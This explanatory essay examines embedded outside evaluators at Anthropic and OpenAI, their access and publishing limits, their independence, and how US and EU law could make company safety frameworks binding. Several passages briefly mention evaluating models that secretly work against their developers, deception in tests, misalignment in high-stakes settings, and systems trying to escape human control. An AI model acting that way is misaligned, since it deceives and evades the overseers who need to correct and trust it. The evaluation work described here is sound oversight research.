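Anthropic started with METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The exceptions include customers' data, legally privileged documents and the internal design of Anthropic's models, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic says it withholds the design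 because METR also works with other developers, a leak would do a lot of harm, and the information rarely helps anyone assess risk.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

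The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. The terms for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
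| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team, with set exceptions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may remove from reports | Information in categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
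| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic can't veto a report | Anything staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories for removal, but METR can say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a removal was justified. Apollo and Transluce can also explain how removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for delays in publication. Transluce will give its full findings, including what the public can't see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's managers.

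The limits on conversations could make broken promises much harder to detect. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a promised test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If the employee isn't on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who feared retaliation might therefore say nothing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

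Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. But he accepts that it plausibly satisfies a vaguer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Altman may still keep his promise, since OpenAI calls this a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

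### What inside access has added

METR's published reviews show that outsiders with access can correct a company's account even when they accept its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

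A second review covered the chance that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

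The outside assessors agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The unpublished version included examples that led them to rate some risks higher than the public evidence suggested, and they recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had withheld. People who read only Anthropic's summary would have learned that the risk was low, but not that it might rise as the models improved.

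Anthropic's public and private statements differed most clearly on how much AI was speeding up its research. Its public report in August said the increase was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two but said that exceeding two was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on a similar doubling, so a small difference near that figure could decide whether they apply. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

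Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silent deletion, but other researchers can't check METR's reasoning without the missing evidence.

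These reviews also assessed risk more than compliance. A company can keep every promise in its framework and still be dangerous, or break a paperwork rule without endangering anyone. To calculate a fulfilment rate, assessors would have to record whether a company had kept each of its promises.

Outside assessors would have difficulty checking many current promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make claims structured enough for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An assessor can check the date of a test in a company's records, but can't judge whether safeguards are "adequate" if the company never defined the term, even with full access.

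### Independence when the company grants the access

Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The two OpenAI pilots will end on schedule unless OpenAI agrees to continue them, so an assessor that hopes to return has some reason to avoid offending the company.

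Gyges also points to personal connections. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. But the field is small, and excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude many of the people who know how to test its models.

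Assessors could also face financial pressure. Anthropic says they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce is accepting computing power and facilities from OpenAI for its pilot, but no money. Anthropic is discussing similar self-funded work with METR, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its assessments. Anthropic would prefer government money or a fund with several contributors, but neither exists yet. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI could still have reason to please it.

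METR's record counts in its favour, since it criticised Anthropic's evidence and methods even when Anthropic could have stopped publication. But when a company can veto reviews, the published ones don't show whether it would have blocked a more damaging one. The right to publish without permission is therefore important even if Anthropic never wanted to block anything.

The number of assessors also limits what they can check. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months when it reviewed one part of an earlier Anthropic report. Six people can't do that for everything a large AI developer does, so they have to choose which promises to examine.

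### How deception law can apply to a pledge

An outside assessor can publicize a broken promise but can't fine the company for it. A government might be able to, even if no law requires the company to keep the promise. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important enough to affect their choices. If an AI company falsely tells customers that it tests whether each of its models could help someone with biological weapons, the FTC could argue that it deceived customers who chose the product partly for its safety.

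Facebook voluntarily promised users that they could keep their information private, then allowed some of it to become public. The FTC accused the company of deception, and in 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order that banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required regular outside assessments. In 2019 the FTC found that Facebook had violated the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC usually can't obtain a fine for a first deception of this kind, so a company may face a large penalty only if it breaks a later agreement with the government to stop.

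It is harder to bring a legal case against a company that changes a promise openly. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or keeps repeating it after abandoning the practice. To bring a deception case over the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped, the FTC would need evidence that the pledge misled people while it was in force, such as records showing that managers had already decided never to pause.

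Investors can sue a company under securities law, but they generally have to show that it made a false statement that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because they relied on the statement. Buyers of shares sold in a public offering can hold the company responsible for a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. This will matter for Anthropic when it sells shares to the public.

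Companies often defend themselves by calling a statement puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court accepted this argument when shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna over statements about its integrity and its commitment to following regulations. Securities law therefore makes vague promises safer for a company than specific ones. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would probably count as puffery, while "two outside organisations tested this model before release" could be proved false.

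### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

Laws in California, New York and the European Union address AI safety directly. Williams and Freund note that all three draw on the voluntary frameworks that companies had already written.

| Law | Main duty | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
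| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a report to the state within 72 hours of a serious incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 requires companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The company must then follow it. If a framework promises a test before every release and the company skips one, California's attorney general can sue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about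 catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can bring a case for these penalties. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken both SB 53 and its own framework, which OpenAI denied. The watchdog can publish its interpretation of the disputed wording and press the state to act, but it can't ask a court to impose the fine. Such disputes are easier to resolve under SB 53 than under the Seoul commitments because a judge could in principle decide what OpenAI had promised.

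For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.01% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. A court could count several violations separately, and an official finding might hurt the company more than the fine by reducing trust in it. But if a promised delay would cost $50 million in sales, the threat of a single $1 million fine won't do much to make the company wait.

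The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories must write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and report on the risks of particular models. The office can therefore check promises that a company hasn't made public, which may help enforcement but leaves journalists and researchers with little to compare.

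The American laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed national law that would override many of them. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. If Congress replaced the state laws with one that required companies to publish frameworks but not to follow them, the main penalty for breaking a framework would again be damage to the company's reputation.

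### Why a fine can lead companies to promise less

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside organisations will test each major model for at least 30 days, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first tests its new model for 20 days and the second for five, only the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine, although it tested for four times as long. Its lawyers would have good reason to recommend removing the 30-day minimum before the next release.

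SB 53 does little to prevent this. It lists subjects that a framework must cover, but mostly lets the company decide what to promise about each one. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and an explanation within 30 days of a material change. In the earlier model, the law increases what a company loses by lapsing quietly but leaves r, the loss from rewriting, fairly low.

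The climate cases suggest that legal penalties can lead companies to weaken their pledges. JBS, for example, settled New York's lawsuit by downgrading its net-zero pledge to a goal. For AI companies the evidence is less clear. Anthropic made its new safety goals explicitly non-binding less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for rewriting its policy, and OpenAI and Google had loosened theirs before the law existed. Researchers could use Stelling and colleagues' criteria to score frameworks written before and after January 2026, though they would still have to separate the law's effect from that of growing competition.

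Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets a company promise more in the voluntary policy without automatically risking a fine under SB 53 if it falls short. But people may read the voluntary policy and assume that the state can enforce it. The bans on misleading statements could still apply to what Anthropic says about that policy.

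Companies have reasons to promise more than the minimum. Customers or employees may prefer a company with firmer rules, and an attorney general could argue that an empty framework doesn't meet SB 53's requirements. Williams and Freund think a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave in place a commitment it won't follow. If the threat of a fine makes a company delete a promise it never meant to keep, the public loses little protection and gets a more accurate idea of what to expect.

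### Possible remedies

One remedy is a law requiring every framework to name the tests a company will run, the result that will trigger stronger safeguards and the minimum time outside assessors will have. The developer that promised "appropriate" testing would then lose its advantage over the one that promised 30 days. But officials would have to keep the requirements up to date, and tests in this field soon become outdated, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. If the law instead let each company set its own numbers, many would pick ones they could easily meet.

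Another option is to require companies to announce a weaker rule before it takes effect. If a company gave 60 days' notice and published its reasons, critics could object before it released a model under the new terms. Companies should be able to strengthen their safeguards immediately, because a delay would be harmful if the old rule turned out to be a mistake. Someone would have to decide which changes weaken a rule, and companies and critics may disagree, as Anthropic and its critics did over its narrower security standard. Making promises harder to withdraw would also deter some companies from making them.

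Lower fines for breaches that a company reports itself would reduce the temptation to hide them. Anthropic disclosed several missed requirements in 2024, when no law could fine it for them. A company that did the same today for the framework the law requires could be giving the attorney general evidence against it. But Potoski and Prakash found worse compliance in states with this kind of legal protection, which is some reason to reduce the fine for an honest report rather than abolish it.

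Governments could also give embedded assessors a legal right to enter AI companies, take over their funding and let them report breaches to a regulator. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but someone who works for METR may not qualify. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support assessors' funding, access and independence. Public funding would remove one conflict of interest, and a legal right of entry would stop a company from ending an inconvenient assessment. But employees may speak less freely to someone who can start a legal case, and Anthropic currently encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.
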